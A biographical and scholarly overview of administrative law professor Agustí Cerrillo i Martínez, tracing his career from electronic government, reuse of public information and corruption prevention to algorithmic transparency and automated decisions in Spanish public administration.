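# Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez: a career in administrative law, from electronic government to public-sector AI

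## Education, university posts and public offices

Agustí Cerrillo i Martínez is professor of administrative law at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC), an online university in Barcelona. He studies how public authorities handle and disclose information. His research has moved from government websites to open data, the prevention of corruption and, since the late 2010s, artificial intelligence. His publications appear under both "Cerrillo i Martínez" and "Cerrillo Martínez".

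Administrative law governs how public authorities act and how people can challenge what they do. When a town council refuses a building licence, administrative law determines which body may decide, what procedure it must follow, when it must give reasons and where the applicant can appeal. Much of this protection depends on knowing the authority's reasons, because someone who cannot learn the grounds for a refusal can hardly contest them, and a court then has little to review.

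AI makes those grounds harder to find. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica*, give technical, legal and organisational reasons. The internal workings of many systems are hard to interpret, and intellectual property and data protection can block disclosure. Public bodies also often lack information about the systems they use, or withhold it for fear that people will evade the system's decisions. Cerrillo had worked on access to government files since at least 2003, so legal limits and poor record-keeping were familiar problems to him, though AI made them harder.

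The Spanish government now takes a similar view. The *Guía para la adopción ética de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), which the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital issued for public bodies in November, allows AI to assist public employees but leaves the final decision and the responsibility for it with people. It also requires every use of AI to follow the principle of good administration, roughly the duty to decide carefully, impartially and for stated reasons.

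### Two routes to public information

Spanish transparency law gives the public access to official information in two ways. Proactive publication requires an authority to put certain information on its website or transparency portal without being asked. The right of access to public information allows any person to request information that an authority holds, and the authority must supply it unless a legal limit applies, such as the protection of personal data.

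Publishing information makes it available to everybody, but an authority only has to publish what falls within the categories in the law. A person can request far more, but only if they know it exists, so somebody who has never heard that an authority uses an algorithm will not request its documentation.

*E-informació*, an early article by Cerrillo i Martínez, began as a paper for a political science congress in September 2003. It describes the long shift from secrecy as a principle of administration to two fairly recent routes to information, first enforceable rights of access and then public information services on the internet.

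### Degrees, teaching and management at the UOC

Cerrillo took a law degree at the Universitat de Barcelona in 1994 and a degree in political science at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in 1996. He completed his doctorate in law at the Universitat de Barcelona in 2003. These dates come from the CV that AQU Catalunya (2016), the Catalan agency for quality in universities, published.

He had been teaching for two years by the time he finished his doctorate. His CV lists five subjects for 2001–2002: the two general courses in administrative law, the public law of Catalonia, civil service law and planning law. It does not name the university where he taught them, so it is unclear from this list when he joined the UOC. His earliest dated post there is from 2006.

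From 2004–2005 he also taught the law of tourism and a master's course on how the information society was changing law. He gave the master's course in eleven of the twelve academic years from 2004–2005 to 2015–2016, more than any other course on his CV. The CV lists environmental law twice. He later taught courses for future practising lawyers on litigation in the administrative and labour courts, and from 2013 two courses on the legal rules of electronic administration, which means conducting public business by digital means. He also wrote teaching material on that subject, including *Fonaments de l'Administració electrònica* (2019), a UOC course text.

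Early in his career, Cerrillo directed the UOC's law programme (2006 to 2008) and its postgraduate course in electronic administration (2006 to 2010). He headed the Faculty of Law and Political Science from 2008 to 2013. His management work affected his teaching, and his CV shows that every course he gave from 2010–2011 to 2013–2014 was at master's level.

While he headed the faculty, he also served on committees for new degrees. In 2009 he chaired those for the degree in criminology and the master's in taxation. In 2012 he chaired three more, for master's degrees in legal practice, in human rights and democracy, and in policy evaluation and electronic administration. He was a member of the committees for the degrees in law and labour relations in 2008, and joined the committee for the master's in the information and knowledge society in 2009.

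By October 2016 he held a full professorship on contract, not a civil service chair. Spanish academics can submit their research for assessment in six-year blocks, and AQU Catalunya recorded three positive assessments for him. Those blocks cover eighteen years, so his assessed research began no later than about 1998, well before his doctorate.

### Síndic de Greuges, 2015 to 2022

In 2015 Cerrillo became the UOC's Síndic de Greuges (ombudsperson). He was the third person to hold the post, after Josep Coll (2008–2013) and Pere Fabra (2013–2015), according to the UOC's *Annual Report of the Sindicatura de Greuges (ombuds office)*. Teresa Sancho, a professor of mathematics education, joined the office in April 2022 and replaced him that September, according to the UOC's *Memoria de la Sindicatura de Greuges* for 2021–2022.

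The UOC foundation's board of trustees appoints the ombudsperson on the rector's proposal. The ombudsperson defends members of the university against discriminatory or arbitrary treatment, and acts independently of its other authorities. According to the UOC's *Sindicatura de Greuges (Ombuds office)*, the ombudsperson can issue warnings, suggestions and recommendations but cannot change or annul a decision. Complainants must first try the university's ordinary channels.

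Demand for the office grew quickly. In 2019–2020 Cerrillo opened 89 files, which led to 65 decisions and three general recommendations. In his report for that year, published by the UOC, he attributed much of the increase to the pandemic, because many students wrote to him between April and June 2020 believing that the university's emergency measures infringed their rights. In 2021–2022, his last year, the office received 355 complaints and queries, 90 percent more than in 2018–2019, at a university with about 82,000 enrolled students. He opened files on 99 of them and passed the other 256 to the university's services because the complainants had not yet used the channels open to them. The decisions favoured the complainant in 16.2 percent of cases, up from 10.9 percent the year before. Assessment accounted for the most cases, with 103.

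His three recommendations from that year are small in scale, but they show what the work consisted of.

- Three undergraduates complained that the assessment model of a course had changed just as they were enrolling. The UOC had updated one part of its course information and left another as it was, so the two no longer agreed. Cerrillo recommended that students get accurate, complete information about the semester they are about to enrol in, and not the one still running.
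- The UOC had never counted subjects that appeared as "transferred" on a student's certificate from another university. He asked it to recognise them wherever the documents allowed, and to automate the process. The university changed its criteria but kept the work manual: there were few such cases, and staff had to check in each one that the student had not already used the credits towards another degree.
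- Students have four attempts to pass a course and must then apply for permission to stay on the programme. One student said that nobody had told her. The rule was on the virtual campus and on the university's official website, but students received no notice when they failed for the fourth time. Cerrillo recommended an automatic notice that explains what to do next.

The UOC adopted all three. The last case shows the limits of publication, since the person who most needed the rule missed it even though the university had made it public.

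Cerrillo's academic subject and his office overlapped more directly in July 2016, when he spoke about Catalonia's 2014 transparency law to the ombudspersons of the Xarxa Vives, a network of universities. In *La transparència a les universitats*, Cerrillo (2016) told them that transparency in a university is not an end in itself, and tied it to the university's task of creating and spreading knowledge, to good governance and good administration, and to accountability. This view matters for his later work because it raises the question of what a given piece of information is for and who can use it.

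The CEDU, the national conference of Spain's university ombudspersons, elected him to its executive committee in Valladolid in October 2019, according to UOC's *Report of the Sindicatura de greuges* for 2019–2020, and he served as its secretary until the 2022–2023 academic year. After leaving office, he took part in a debate on safeguards and sanctions in academic fraud cases at the conference's twenty-eighth national meeting, in Mallorca.

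### The Legal Advisory Commission

In July 2020, while Cerrillo was still ombudsperson, the Catalan government appointed him to its Legal Advisory Commission (Comissió Jurídica Assessora), together with Esther Arroyo and Judith Gifreu, and with Albert Lamarca as president. In UOC's *Agustí Cerrillo, appointed member of Government of Catalonia Legal Advisory Commission* (2020), he called the appointment an opportunity to contribute "rigorously and independently" to the legality of what Catalan institutions do.

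The Commission dates from 1932, and a decree of October 1978 restored it. Catalonia's Statute of Autonomy, the region's basic institutional law, makes it the government's high advisory body, as Mora Balcells notes in *La Comissió Jurídica Assessora* (2024). Unlike a court, it gives legal opinions before the authorities act. It considers whether a measure is wise or timely only if the authority expressly asks.

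BOE's *Ley 5/2005, de 2 de mayo, de la Comisión Jurídica Asesora* (2005), the consolidated text of the Catalan law in Spain's official gazette, gives the Commission fifteen members, all jurists of recognised standing. Two are members because of other posts they hold in the Catalan administration, and they cannot draft opinions. One or more of the others draft each opinion, which carries their names, and the members approve it by majority. Dissenting members can attach their own written opinion. The normal time limit for an opinion is two months.

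The government must consult the Commission on any regulation that implements a statute or European Union law, and on any legislation it drafts under powers delegated by parliament. A Catalan decree that implements a statute on transparency or digital administration therefore has to pass through the Commission. Consultation is also mandatory in a list of individual matters, for the Catalan administration and for local authorities alike. Among them are:

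- claims for compensation against a public authority of 50,000 euros or more;
- proceedings in which an authority seeks to annul its own unlawful acts or regulations;
- the termination or annulment of public contracts and concessions, where procurement law requires an opinion;
- changes to municipal boundaries;
- changes to urban plans that would rezone green spaces or sports facilities.

An authority may also consult the Commission when it is not required to, for instance on a bill or on standard contract terms. The Commission's opinions are not normally binding, but an authority that departs from one must give its reasons. If consultation on a regulation was mandatory, the regulation must state whether the government adopted it in agreement with the opinion or merely after seeing it. These requirements give the opinions some force, since an unexplained departure invites a legal challenge.

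Members serve for six years, and the government can reappoint them for six more. The author note to Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico lists him as a member of the Commission in 2025. A term that began in July 2020 would have ended in July 2026, and his membership after that date is unconfirmed.

He has had at least one other advisory role, on a committee on the protection of fundamental rights in emergencies. According to Universitat de Lleida's *Tamarit al comite para proteger los derechos fundamentales en situaciones de emergencia*, its members included constitutional and international lawyers, a philosopher and Josep Casadevall, a former vice-president of the European Court of Human Rights. Cerrillo served as a specialist in transparency and data protection.

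### Prizes and research projects

Cerrillo's 2016 CV lists two prizes. In 2004 he and Vicenç Aguado won the Fermín Abella y Blave prize from Spain's National Institute of Public Administration. In 2013 he received the Barcelona Bar Association's Ferrer Eguizábal award for administrative law, in the monograph category of the 2012 competition. The CV lists this award as "2n Premi", which could mean second prize or second edition. Neither this CV nor the 2025 author note lists an editorial post on a journal.

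AI came late into his work. The same CV gives his research keywords in October 2016 as public transparency, electronic administration, public integrity and the fight against corruption, and the five publications he selected for it all dealt with corruption or the disclosure and reuse of public information. Less than four years later, the UOC named the use of AI in public administration among his subjects. By then he was joint principal investigator of a project on the legal challenges of using big data and AI to foster innovation and good administration, funded by the national research programme on the challenges facing society. His entry in the UOC's guide to experts, *Agustí Cerrillo Martínez*, lists only his older subjects of e-government, transparency and public integrity, and places him in the research group GADE.

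His second jointly led national project, DIGITAPIA, examines the digital transition of public administrations and AI, including the risks, and proposes regulation. He leads it with Clara Velasco Rico, an administrative lawyer at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In 2025 she was vice-president of the Catalan commission that protects the right of access to public information.

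## Electronic administration, open data and the prevention of corruption, 2001 to 2017

When Cerrillo began teaching administrative law in 2001, working electronically was optional for Spanish authorities. In 2015 the law made it their normal way of working. *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente*, his chapter in an administrative law textbook, describes the three laws behind the change (Cerrillo Martínez, 2026).

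Law 30/1992 was passed as personal computers were spreading through public offices. It allowed authorities to use electronic means, which Cerrillo considers pioneering by international standards, but each authority could decide whether to offer services such as online licence applications. Law 11/2007 gave people a right to communicate with public authorities electronically, a change its drafters described in the preamble as a move from "may" to "must". Law 39/2015 then made electronic processing the usual way to handle a case, and authorities must now take each procedure through every step electronically and on their own initiative.

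In Cerrillo's account, the first two laws proved insufficient as the technology spread. The law was already adapting to new office machinery in February 1900, when a royal order required all state, provincial and municipal offices to accept typewritten documents on the same terms as handwritten ones. In his view, legislation usually comes late, and authorities meanwhile rely on technical standards, codes of ethics and non-binding texts such as Spain's 2021 Charter of Digital Rights.

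Electronic files also made it easier for people outside the administration to copy and analyse public information in bulk. Cerrillo was writing about this well before the 2015 law.

### Reuse of public sector information

Reuse means that other people take data or documents that a public authority holds and use them for a new purpose. For example, a company might make a map from official survey data or sell economic reports that draw on official statistics.

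The European Union set common rules for reusing public-sector information in Directive 2003/98/EC. According to administracionelectronica.gob.es (2011), the Spanish government's site on electronic administration, the directive did not change each country's rules on access and let all interested third parties use public information on the same conditions. Spain implemented it through Law 37/2007. In the law's preamble (BOE, *Ley 37/2007, de 16 de noviembre, sobre reutilización de la información*, 2007), legislators cited growth and jobs, as well as the value of public information for citizens as an element of transparency.

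Cerrillo-i-Martínez (2012) used the Spanish law as a case study in *The Reuse of Public Sector Information in Europe*, an article in the *European Law Journal*. He argued that reuse could increase transparency, although this was not the directive's purpose. Authorities spread public information, but so do companies, which use it as raw material for products, and citizens, who turn it into something richer than the original.

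He distinguished reuse from proactive publication and the right of access. Authorities do not publish everything they release, so a person who requests a document may be the only one who ever sees it. Much of what they release or publish has no value for reuse. A company that sells a map need not show anyone the survey data behind it, so commercial reuse can occur without the public learning more about its government. The mechanisms are more closely linked in the United States, where access readily leads to reuse and agencies put documents of sufficient general interest online once three people have requested them.

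In *El govern obert*, a UOC course text, Cerrillo i Martínez (2019) calls publication "active" transparency, access "passive" transparency and reuse "collaborative" transparency. "Collaborative" fits best where citizens use the information to check on the authority. For example, a council may satisfy the law by publishing its contracts one at a time, but someone has to collect several hundred of them to notice that the same firm keeps winning.

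This benefit depends on somebody outside the administration doing the work, and on consistent rules. *Rights of Access to Public Sector Information*, an article on European and national access law, warns that reuse requirements may harm transparency if they are inconsistent with a country's own access laws.

AQU Catalunya lists a second article by Cerrillo from 2012, *Fundamental interest and open data for re-use*, in the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*. Open data are data that authorities publish in standard digital formats so that anyone can process them. *Datos abiertos*, another UOC course text, treats open data as a development of both transparency and reuse, and emphasises information that people can easily use.

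### Disclosure as a check on corruption

Cerrillo's other main subject in these years was public integrity, the rules and practices that keep officials acting in the public interest. His 2014 book, *El principio de integridad en la contratación pública*, deals with conflicts of interest and corruption in public procurement, the process through which authorities buy works, goods and services. For example, an official who helps choose the winning bid has a conflict of interest if they have a personal stake in one of the bidders.

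Two years later, in *La difusión de información pública como instrumento para la prevención*, Cerrillo i Martínez (2016) asked how far transparency law could help prevent corruption and compared the laws of eleven of Spain's autonomous communities, or regions. He cited research linking more information to less corruption, but did not treat the matter as settled. The political scientists Monika Bauhr and Marcia Grimes, for example, had argued that where corruption is routine, exposing it can make people give up on politics. Cerrillo had also pointed out in 2012 that the institutions promoting transparency often take part in corruption themselves.

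He therefore set five conditions. Information must be available, of good quality, accessible and reusable, and someone must enforce the duty to publish it.

The regional laws often required the publication of more than a hundred categories of information, but Cerrillo found gaps where corruption was most likely. Only a few laws required senior officials to publish their diaries, which can reveal contact with a bidder before an authority awards a contract. Only Aragon's law covered politically appointed advisers, whose names might point to nepotism.

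The same was true of contracts. The laws covered the price, the winner and later modifications, which had hidden many corruption cases. Six of the laws also covered subcontracting. But they generally left out the preliminary studies, which could show whether a business had prompted the authority to make the purchase. They also contained little about bidders' conflicts of interest or how well the winner had performed. Cerrillo's 2014 book had identified cost overruns on infrastructure as a frequent source of irregularities, but Aragon's was the only law he cited that required authorities to publish such overruns.

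Cerrillo used "quality" to mean that information is true, objective, useful and up to date. Andalusia and Murcia required quarterly updates, and Catalonia required authorities to give the dates of the last and next updates. But authorities faced no legal consequences for publishing poor information, apart from those under the general penalty systems.

Accessible information is easy to find and understand, and free of charge. All the regional laws provided for a transparency portal, but they differed on whether it needed features such as a search engine or a site map. A portal can have such features and still be hard to use. In *El govern obert*, Cerrillo quotes the national transparency council's example of a search for road investment in 2016 on the central government's portal, which produced 25 results. The first was an official's CV, and another was a report on women's sport at the Olympics.

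Reusability depends largely on file formats. A computer can process thousands of records far more easily in CSV or XML, which store data in a regular structure, than in PDF. Law 37/2007 set conditions for reuse but did not oblige authorities to make it easy, and the national transparency law of 2013 stated only a preference for reusable formats. Catalonia required them, while Castilla y León required people to obtain a licence before reusing data.

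Enforcement matters because officials with something to hide have strong reasons not to publish it. Catalonia had the toughest penalties Cerrillo found. The gravest breaches could bring fines of 6,001 to 12,000 euros, dismissal, and bans from senior office of up to five years. Its commission on access to information could not deal with failures to publish information proactively, but the law gave a supervisory role to the Anti-Fraud Office and the regional ombudsman, the Síndic de Greuges of Catalonia (a separate office from the one Cerrillo held at the UOC). He recommended this model to other regions because such bodies could find out whether an authority had failed to publish something through neglect or to conceal wrongdoing.

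Money was also a problem. Cerrillo Martínez found in *L'administració de la transparència pública* that most authorities were applying the new laws with their existing resources. Castilla y León's law required the regional ombudsman to take on the transparency work without more staff or spending.

In 2016 he concluded that the regional laws were not enough to prevent corruption and that their effect might be very limited. Authorities could still improve on this by publishing more than the minimum.

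### The evaluation of the Catalan transparency law

Catalonia's Law 19/2014 required the regional ombudsman to evaluate every year how the law was applied. Cerrillo designed the evaluation with Manuel Villoria, of the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos in Madrid, and Juli Ponce Solé, of the Universitat de Barcelona. *Implementation of the transparency laws in Catalonia* (Villoria, Cerrillo-Martínez and Ponce-Solé, 2023) brought together five rounds of surveys from 2015 to 2020. The three researchers started from the view that the law was good but had achieved little, and they hypothesized that authorities had applied it weakly.

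They used several methods:

- Questionnaires went to more than 1,000 public bodies. After a poor first year, over 90 percent of them answered most of the questions.
- The Fundació Carles Pi i Sunyer examined more than 2,400 transparency portals each year.
- Testers posing as ordinary citizens requested information from 132 bodies in the first year and 731 in 2020. They asked for the kind of information that helps to prevent corruption, and recorded whether each body replied, how long it took and what reasons it gave for any refusal.
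- Researchers assessed the quality of decisions on access requests, codes of conduct and more than 350 citizens' charters, in which an authority commits itself to standards of service.
- They also held 25 in-depth interviews with officials and others who mattered to the law's application.

The Catalan government and the large municipalities met close to 90 percent of their publication duties from the start. They already had practice, because Transparency International had been ranking Spanish councils since 2008 and regions since 2010. In *El govern obert*, Cerrillo reports that the average score in the council ranking rose from 70.9 out of 100 in 2012 to 89.7 in 2017 for the 110 councils assessed across Spain. But Spain has more than 8,000 municipalities, and in Catalonia the small ones did much worse. The table shows the share of smaller Catalan municipalities that published two kinds of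 document relevant to conflicts of interest.

| Inhabitants | Declarations of assets, 2018 | Declarations of assets, 2021 | Codes of ethics, 2018 | Codes of ethics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 to 20,000 | 50% | 66% | 18.5% | 56% |
| 500 to 5,000 | 16% | 30% | 19% | 33% |
| Under 500 | 12% | 16% | 10% | 23% |

Only 7 percent of municipalities with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants published statistics on their procurement. Few authorities of any size published in reusable formats. Lobbying was also hard to follow. Public bodies held 6,619 meetings with lobby groups in 2020, but only 22 bodies published their contacts. Villoria and colleagues concluded that the information people would need to detect favouritism or conflicts of interest was the weakest overall.

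Compliance with the right of access was somewhat better. Requests rose from 9,127 in 2016, the law's first full year, to 11,199 in 2019, then fell to 9,874 in 2020. Public bodies answered 47 percent of the testers' requests in the first round and 80 percent in the latest, but they met the one-month time limit for only about two thirds of requests. In 36 percent of cases the body supplied the information without a formal decision, for instance by email, which the researchers took as a sign that the official procedure was too cumbersome. More than a third of public bodies had received no requests.

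Penalties were rare, with public bodies reporting a total of 30 sanctions over the four years with figures, none of them on the Catalan government. Complaints fell from 75 in 2017 to 51 in 2020, and the researchers suggested that people may have come to think complaining was pointless.

The researchers judged the law's impact by public opinion and the quality of government. Trust in Catalan institutions never rose much above 5 out of 10 and was lower overall than in 2014. Catalonia's score had also declined on a European index of quality of government that covers health, education and policing. Perceived corruption fell between 2014 and 2020, but about 80 percent of people still considered corruption a fairly or very serious problem. The researchers attributed the fall partly to the absence of major new scandals, though they thought the law might have helped.

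Their hypothesis did not fully hold. The government and larger towns had applied the transparency rules acceptably, so weak application could not easily explain the poor results for Catalonia as a whole. The researchers could not rule it out as a partial cause, but they suggested two other explanations for future study. Authorities had neglected the law's provisions on good governance, such as citizens' charters and the evaluation of regulations, and political polarisation may have cancelled out any gains.

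The study could not have established the cause in any case. The data on trust and corruption covered Catalonia as a whole, so the researchers could not compare confidence in councils that obeyed the law with confidence in those that ignored it. The corruption figures also measure how much corruption people believe there is, which may differ from the actual amount.

The results leave Cerrillo's 2016 argument largely untested, because he had expected disclosure to help where all five conditions held, and in Catalonia reusability and enforcement were almost entirely missing. The results do count against the simpler hope that publishing a lot of information will by itself restore trust. They also weaken his case for Catalonia as a model of enforcement, since its severe penalties and additional supervisors made little difference in practice.

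Cerrillo still called for enforcement in the twelve proposals he contributed to *La reforma de la regulación de transparencia y buen gobierno en España* (Barrero Rodríguez, Bermúdez Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), which discussed how to reform the national law. Several match problems in the Catalan evaluation: a simpler access procedure, shorter time limits, stronger transparency authorities, more information about lobbying and a system of penalties. He also wanted authorities to publish information about their algorithms. The contributors disagreed about how strong the right of access is. Javier Bermúdez Sánchez denied that it is a fundamental right, while Mónica Martínez López-Sáez described it as one only "a medias" (halfway).

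### Public data and AI

The first of the twelve proposals was to move towards "transparency of data". By then data had gained a new use in AI, which relies on algorithms and data, as Cerrillo explains in his 2026 chapter. Machine-learning algorithms find patterns in the data they receive. He wrote about the connection between data and AI in a 2021 article on data governance, with Casadesús de Mingo, and in a 2023 chapter on reuse and AI. Data governance covers who in an organisation is responsible for its data and how the organisation collects, keeps and shares them.

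In 2012 he described public information as raw material for companies and citizens. Algorithms can now use it too, including those used by public authorities. His earlier conditions still apply, because a system that learns from incomplete or outdated records is likely to repeat their errors. But good data do not make it easier to understand how the system reaches its results, and from 2018 he addressed the opacity of algorithms as a separate subject.

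## Algorithms and automated decisions, 2018 to 2022

On 7 November 2018 Cerrillo gave a seminar at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra, *L'ús de la intel·ligència artificial a les Administracions públiques*, on how public authorities use AI and how this affects administrative law. A research group that studies how institutions evolve hosted it. Two years earlier, his research keywords had not included AI. He had probably begun planning this work well before the seminar, though, because the national project on big data, AI and good administration that he led with Juli Ponce Solé has a reference number from 2017.

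Cerrillo published three articles on the subject in 2019. In the most general, *Challenges and opportunities in the use of artificial intelligence in public administration*, published in the UOC journal *Oikonomics*, he observed that public authorities were adopting AI more slowly than other sectors, though some already used it to analyse data, make decisions, detect fraud and provide services. In a short piece in Catalan, *L'ús d'algoritmes en la presa de decisions administratives*, he listed experimental projects such as chatbots, services offered before anyone applies for them, software that reads the number plates of passing cars, and driverless public transport. In his introduction to *La transformación digital de la Administración local*, he warned that an authority can use AI to automate a process without improving it in any important way.

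The *Oikonomics* article lists five problems: lack of transparency, bias and discrimination, weaker procedural safeguards, liability for damage, and the effect on public employment. In his 2026 textbook chapter, Cerrillo Martínez explains that bias can come from the people who design an algorithm or from data that reproduce existing prejudice. He adds that a faulty algorithm can do more damage than one careless official because it may repeat the same mistake in every case. He also cites Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's 2017 estimate that 47 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation within ten or twenty years. That estimate concerned the United States, so it is weak evidence about Spanish public offices.

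The other two articles were for lawyers. *How Can We Open The Black Box Of Public Administration?* (2019), in the *Revista Catalana de Dret Públic*, is about the opacity of algorithms and ways to hold authorities accountable for decisions that rely on them. The third article's title is a question: do new technical realities need new legal concepts? It appeared in the *Revista General de Derecho Administrativo*, in the same issue as Ponce's case for reserving some decisions to humans.

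### What counts as automated administrative action

Spanish law already had a concept for decisions that a computer takes alone. The General Tax Law of 2003 let the tax authorities act automatically, and Law 11/2007 extended the idea to the rest of the administration. Article 41 of Law 40/2015 now defines automated administrative action much as the 2007 law did. In *Actividad administrativa automatizada y utilización de algoritmos*, a chapter he wrote in 2021 or 2022, Cerrillo breaks the definition into three elements.

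- The authority acts entirely by electronic means. Law 40/2015 does not define this term, so Cerrillo turns to the repealed 2007 law, which covered any equipment or system that produces, stores or transmits data. That is broad enough to include AI.
- The action forms part of an administrative procedure, such as a licence application or a fine. A city that runs driverless buses is automating a service, but it is not taking automated administrative action in the strict sense.
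- No public employee intervenes directly.

The third element has caused the most controversy. The jurist Parada Vázquez argued in 1999 that an administrative act expresses a will, and that machines cannot produce one because they have no will. Isaac Martín Delgado concluded in 2009 that automated action was compatible with the existing theory, and Cerrillo regards this as widely accepted. People still have a role under article 41, which requires an authority to decide, before it automates anything, which body will specify, program, maintain and supervise the system, and which body will answer for it if someone appeals.

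The definition leaves out what Cerrillo's textbook describes as the most common use of AI by authorities, which is to support an official who then takes the decision. An official who signs whatever the system recommends has still intervened directly, so the safeguards of article 41 do not apply, even though the person affected may notice no difference.

Within automated action, Cerrillo distinguishes simple routine tasks from software robots and AI. Routine tasks involve checking or communicating data and do not require anyone to interpret the law. In speeding cases, for example, a camera records the offence, and a national centre set up under a 2007 order has since processed more than twenty million reports automatically.

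Software robots imitate an employee's work at a screen by opening applications, copying data between them and filling in forms. The Spanish Social Security administration uses them to register self-employed workers, which has cut the processing time from minutes to seconds. These robots generally follow rules written in advance.

Machine learning relies on patterns in data instead of such written rules. In *La inteligencia artificial ante el desafío de la transparencia algorítmica*, Vestri (2021) mentions VeriPol, a Spanish National Police AI system for detecting false crime reports.

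The difference between written rules and learned patterns has legal consequences. Huergo Lora (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y Administraciones públicas*, points out that when a program applies fixed rules to an individual case, a court can compare the decision with the law without examining the program. He makes an exception for complex operations that nobody could reproduce by hand. Predictive AI is used where the law leaves the authority a margin of judgement, and the prediction influences how the authority exercises that judgement.

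### The causes of opacity

Cerrillo and Velasco (2025) describe many causes of opacity. These operate at different points, so removing one may leave a person no better informed.

A business that wants to know why the tax authority chose it for an inspection may not know that an algorithm played a part. The authority itself may know little about the system, because an outside company built it. Even if the authority has the documentation, it may withhold it so that fraudsters cannot learn how to avoid detection.

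The law can prevent disclosure to protect intellectual property, personal data, public security or suppliers' confidential information. Even if the business obtained and understood everything, the model might have changed since the inspection, because some models keep adjusting as they receive new data.

Authorities can do more about the organisational causes of opacity than about technical complexity, which gets most of the attention. A council can make documentation a condition of the contract before it buys a system, but it has much less power over how easy a neural network is to interpret.

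Spain has struggled even to tell people which programs exist. Law 30/1992 required authorities to publish the characteristics of the programs they used to exercise their powers. Cerrillo reports that they repeatedly failed to comply, and the 2007 law dropped the duty. A 2021 decree now requires authorities to list their automated actions online, describe how each one works and identify the data it uses. A system that only advises an official may still be left off the list, because it falls outside the definition of automated action in article 41.

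Huergo worries less about black boxes. He compares their uncertainty to the margin of error in weather forecasts and opinion polls, which people use without following every calculation. He thinks an authority should not rely on a model when that margin could change the outcome of the case. This is a sensible rule for courts, but applying it requires knowing the margin of error, which the organisational causes of opacity that Cerrillo describes can also hide.

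### The Catalan rulings and the limits of source code

In 2016 Catalonia's commission on access to information (GAIP) had to decide whether an algorithm was public information. A teacher had applied several times to mark university entrance exams and had never been chosen. The authorities said they selected markers by lottery, and the teacher wanted to check this.

The selection began with a draw for a four-digit number, called the seed. Candidates whose own numbers were closest to the seed came first. But a royal decree required at least 40 percent each of university staff and schoolteachers in every subject, and a balance of men and women where possible. A program therefore went through the list as many times as needed to fill every post. The teacher could find out the seed and the final order, but not how the program had produced that order.

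The university council that ran the selection refused to disclose the algorithm, arguing that disclosure could disrupt the process and that decision-making was confidential. GAIP unanimously found for the teacher in its *Resolució de 21 de setembre de 2016, d'estimació de les Reclamacions 123/2016* (2016), which decided two joined complaints. It reasoned that an algorithm is a type of information, whether in words, mathematics or code, so the right of access covers any algorithm that an authority holds. Confidentiality did not apply, because no statute made the selection secret. The commission also saw no interest in hiding the program, because it had to apply fixed criteria without discretion.

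The commission distinguished the algorithm from the source code and ordered the council to supply only the algorithm, which the teacher had requested. But in February 2017 the Catalan government's IT centre replied that no mathematical algorithm existed, because the program's requirements had been coded directly. The teacher received a description in words, which could not show whether the program worked as described.

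So the teacher asked for the code, and GAIP granted this as well in its *Resolució 200/2017, de 21 de juny* (2017). The commission decided that source code is also public information. The council had asked for an expert report on whether disclosure would endanger public security, but the report had not arrived after more than six weeks. The commission considered the danger unlikely and reasoned that any risk of tampering should be met by protecting the computers that ran the program. Intellectual property did not prevent disclosure either, because the Catalan government owned the program. The teacher could use the code to check the selection but needed permission to publish it.

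The program in this case followed fixed rules and used no machine learning. It was opaque because it handled thousands of candidates across many subjects and places, the kind of complex operation that Huergo treats as an exception.

Cerrillo's textbook also treats algorithms as public information. In *Administraciones inteligentes y acceso al código fuente y los algoritmos públicos*, Gutiérrez David (2021) similarly considers transparency legislation a useful way to obtain them. The question of access to source code later reached Spain's Supreme Court in the BOSCO case.

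The source code was enough to answer the teacher's question because the program only followed written instructions. With machine learning, the code sets out how the system learns, but the results also depend on the training data, so two authorities could run identical code and reach different decisions about the same person.

Cerrillo therefore asks for more than code. In the *Revista Catalana* article, he wants citizens to have access to the contents of algorithms and information about how they work. In the textbook, he adds the data used to configure and train them, and the reasons for the particular decision, such as which of the applicant's data the system used. An auditor still needs the code to check whether the authority's description is accurate, but most people who have lost a benefit would learn little from reading the code.

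### Whether algorithms are regulations

If the exam program had been a regulation, the authorities would have had to publish it from the start. A regulation is a general rule that a public authority makes and that ranks below a statute. Andrés Boix Palop argued in 2020 that algorithms are regulations when authorities use them to make decisions or as essential support for decisions. He reasoned that algorithms and regulations serve the same function, which is to set in advance how the administration must act in future cases. Authorities would then have to follow the procedure for making regulations, including public participation, and people could challenge an algorithm in the same ways they can challenge a regulation.

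Luis Arroyo Jiménez disagreed, Vestri reports, arguing that an instrument can steer an authority's future conduct without being a regulation, for instance because it does not take a form that the legal system recognises for rules. Huergo Lora objected that "algorithm" covers too many things to have a single legal treatment. Some algorithms only assist the administration, others supplement legal rules, and others make decisions more objective. In his 2024 article, Huergo describes AI as an instrument for exercising powers that authorities already have. Using AI to carry out an act does not in itself make the act lawful or unlawful.

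Cerrillo thinks there is probably no single answer, because algorithms differ in design, purpose and how much they add to the law. The most useful criterion is how much they add. A program that multiplies income by a tax rate set in a statute adds nothing. The exam program is harder to classify. The decree set the quotas but gave little detail on how to meet them, so someone had to decide the remaining steps, and different steps could have produced different markers. Boix could reasonably call those steps a rule.

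Cerrillo Martínez asks that the general principles of automation, such as transparency, equality and legal certainty, apply to every algorithm, but he does not say where he would draw the line. His approach gives people some protection whichever side is right, but leaves unclear whether they can challenge the algorithm itself or only the decision in their own case. The difference matters a great deal when the same fault has affected thousands of people, most of whom will never appeal.

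The exam case also suggests that whether code counts as a regulation matters less for transparency than for other safeguards. The teacher obtained a right to the code without anyone deciding that question, but public participation and a direct challenge in court would still depend on it.

### Discretionary decisions

Discretionary power lets an authority choose between lawful outcomes, as when it weighs the merits of competing projects. Article 41 does not limit automation to decisions whose result the law fixes. But in 2019 Ponce called for a "reserva de humanidad" (reserve of humanity), which would keep certain decisions for people, and recommended banning the use of AI to exercise discretionary powers. Julián Valero had opposed automating such powers in 2007.

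Boix takes nearly the opposite view and expects AI to contribute most where authorities have discretion. Other jurists take positions between these two. Martín Delgado accepted automation where discretion is slight, as in some technical assessments. Huergo considers it lawful for an authority to use predictions as one factor among several but doubts that AI should make final decisions.

He reasons that if a model wrongly selects a firm for inspection, the inspectors find no offence and open no penalty proceedings. But an authority could not use the same model to settle a doubtful case with legal effects, because the result might depend entirely on the model's margin of error.

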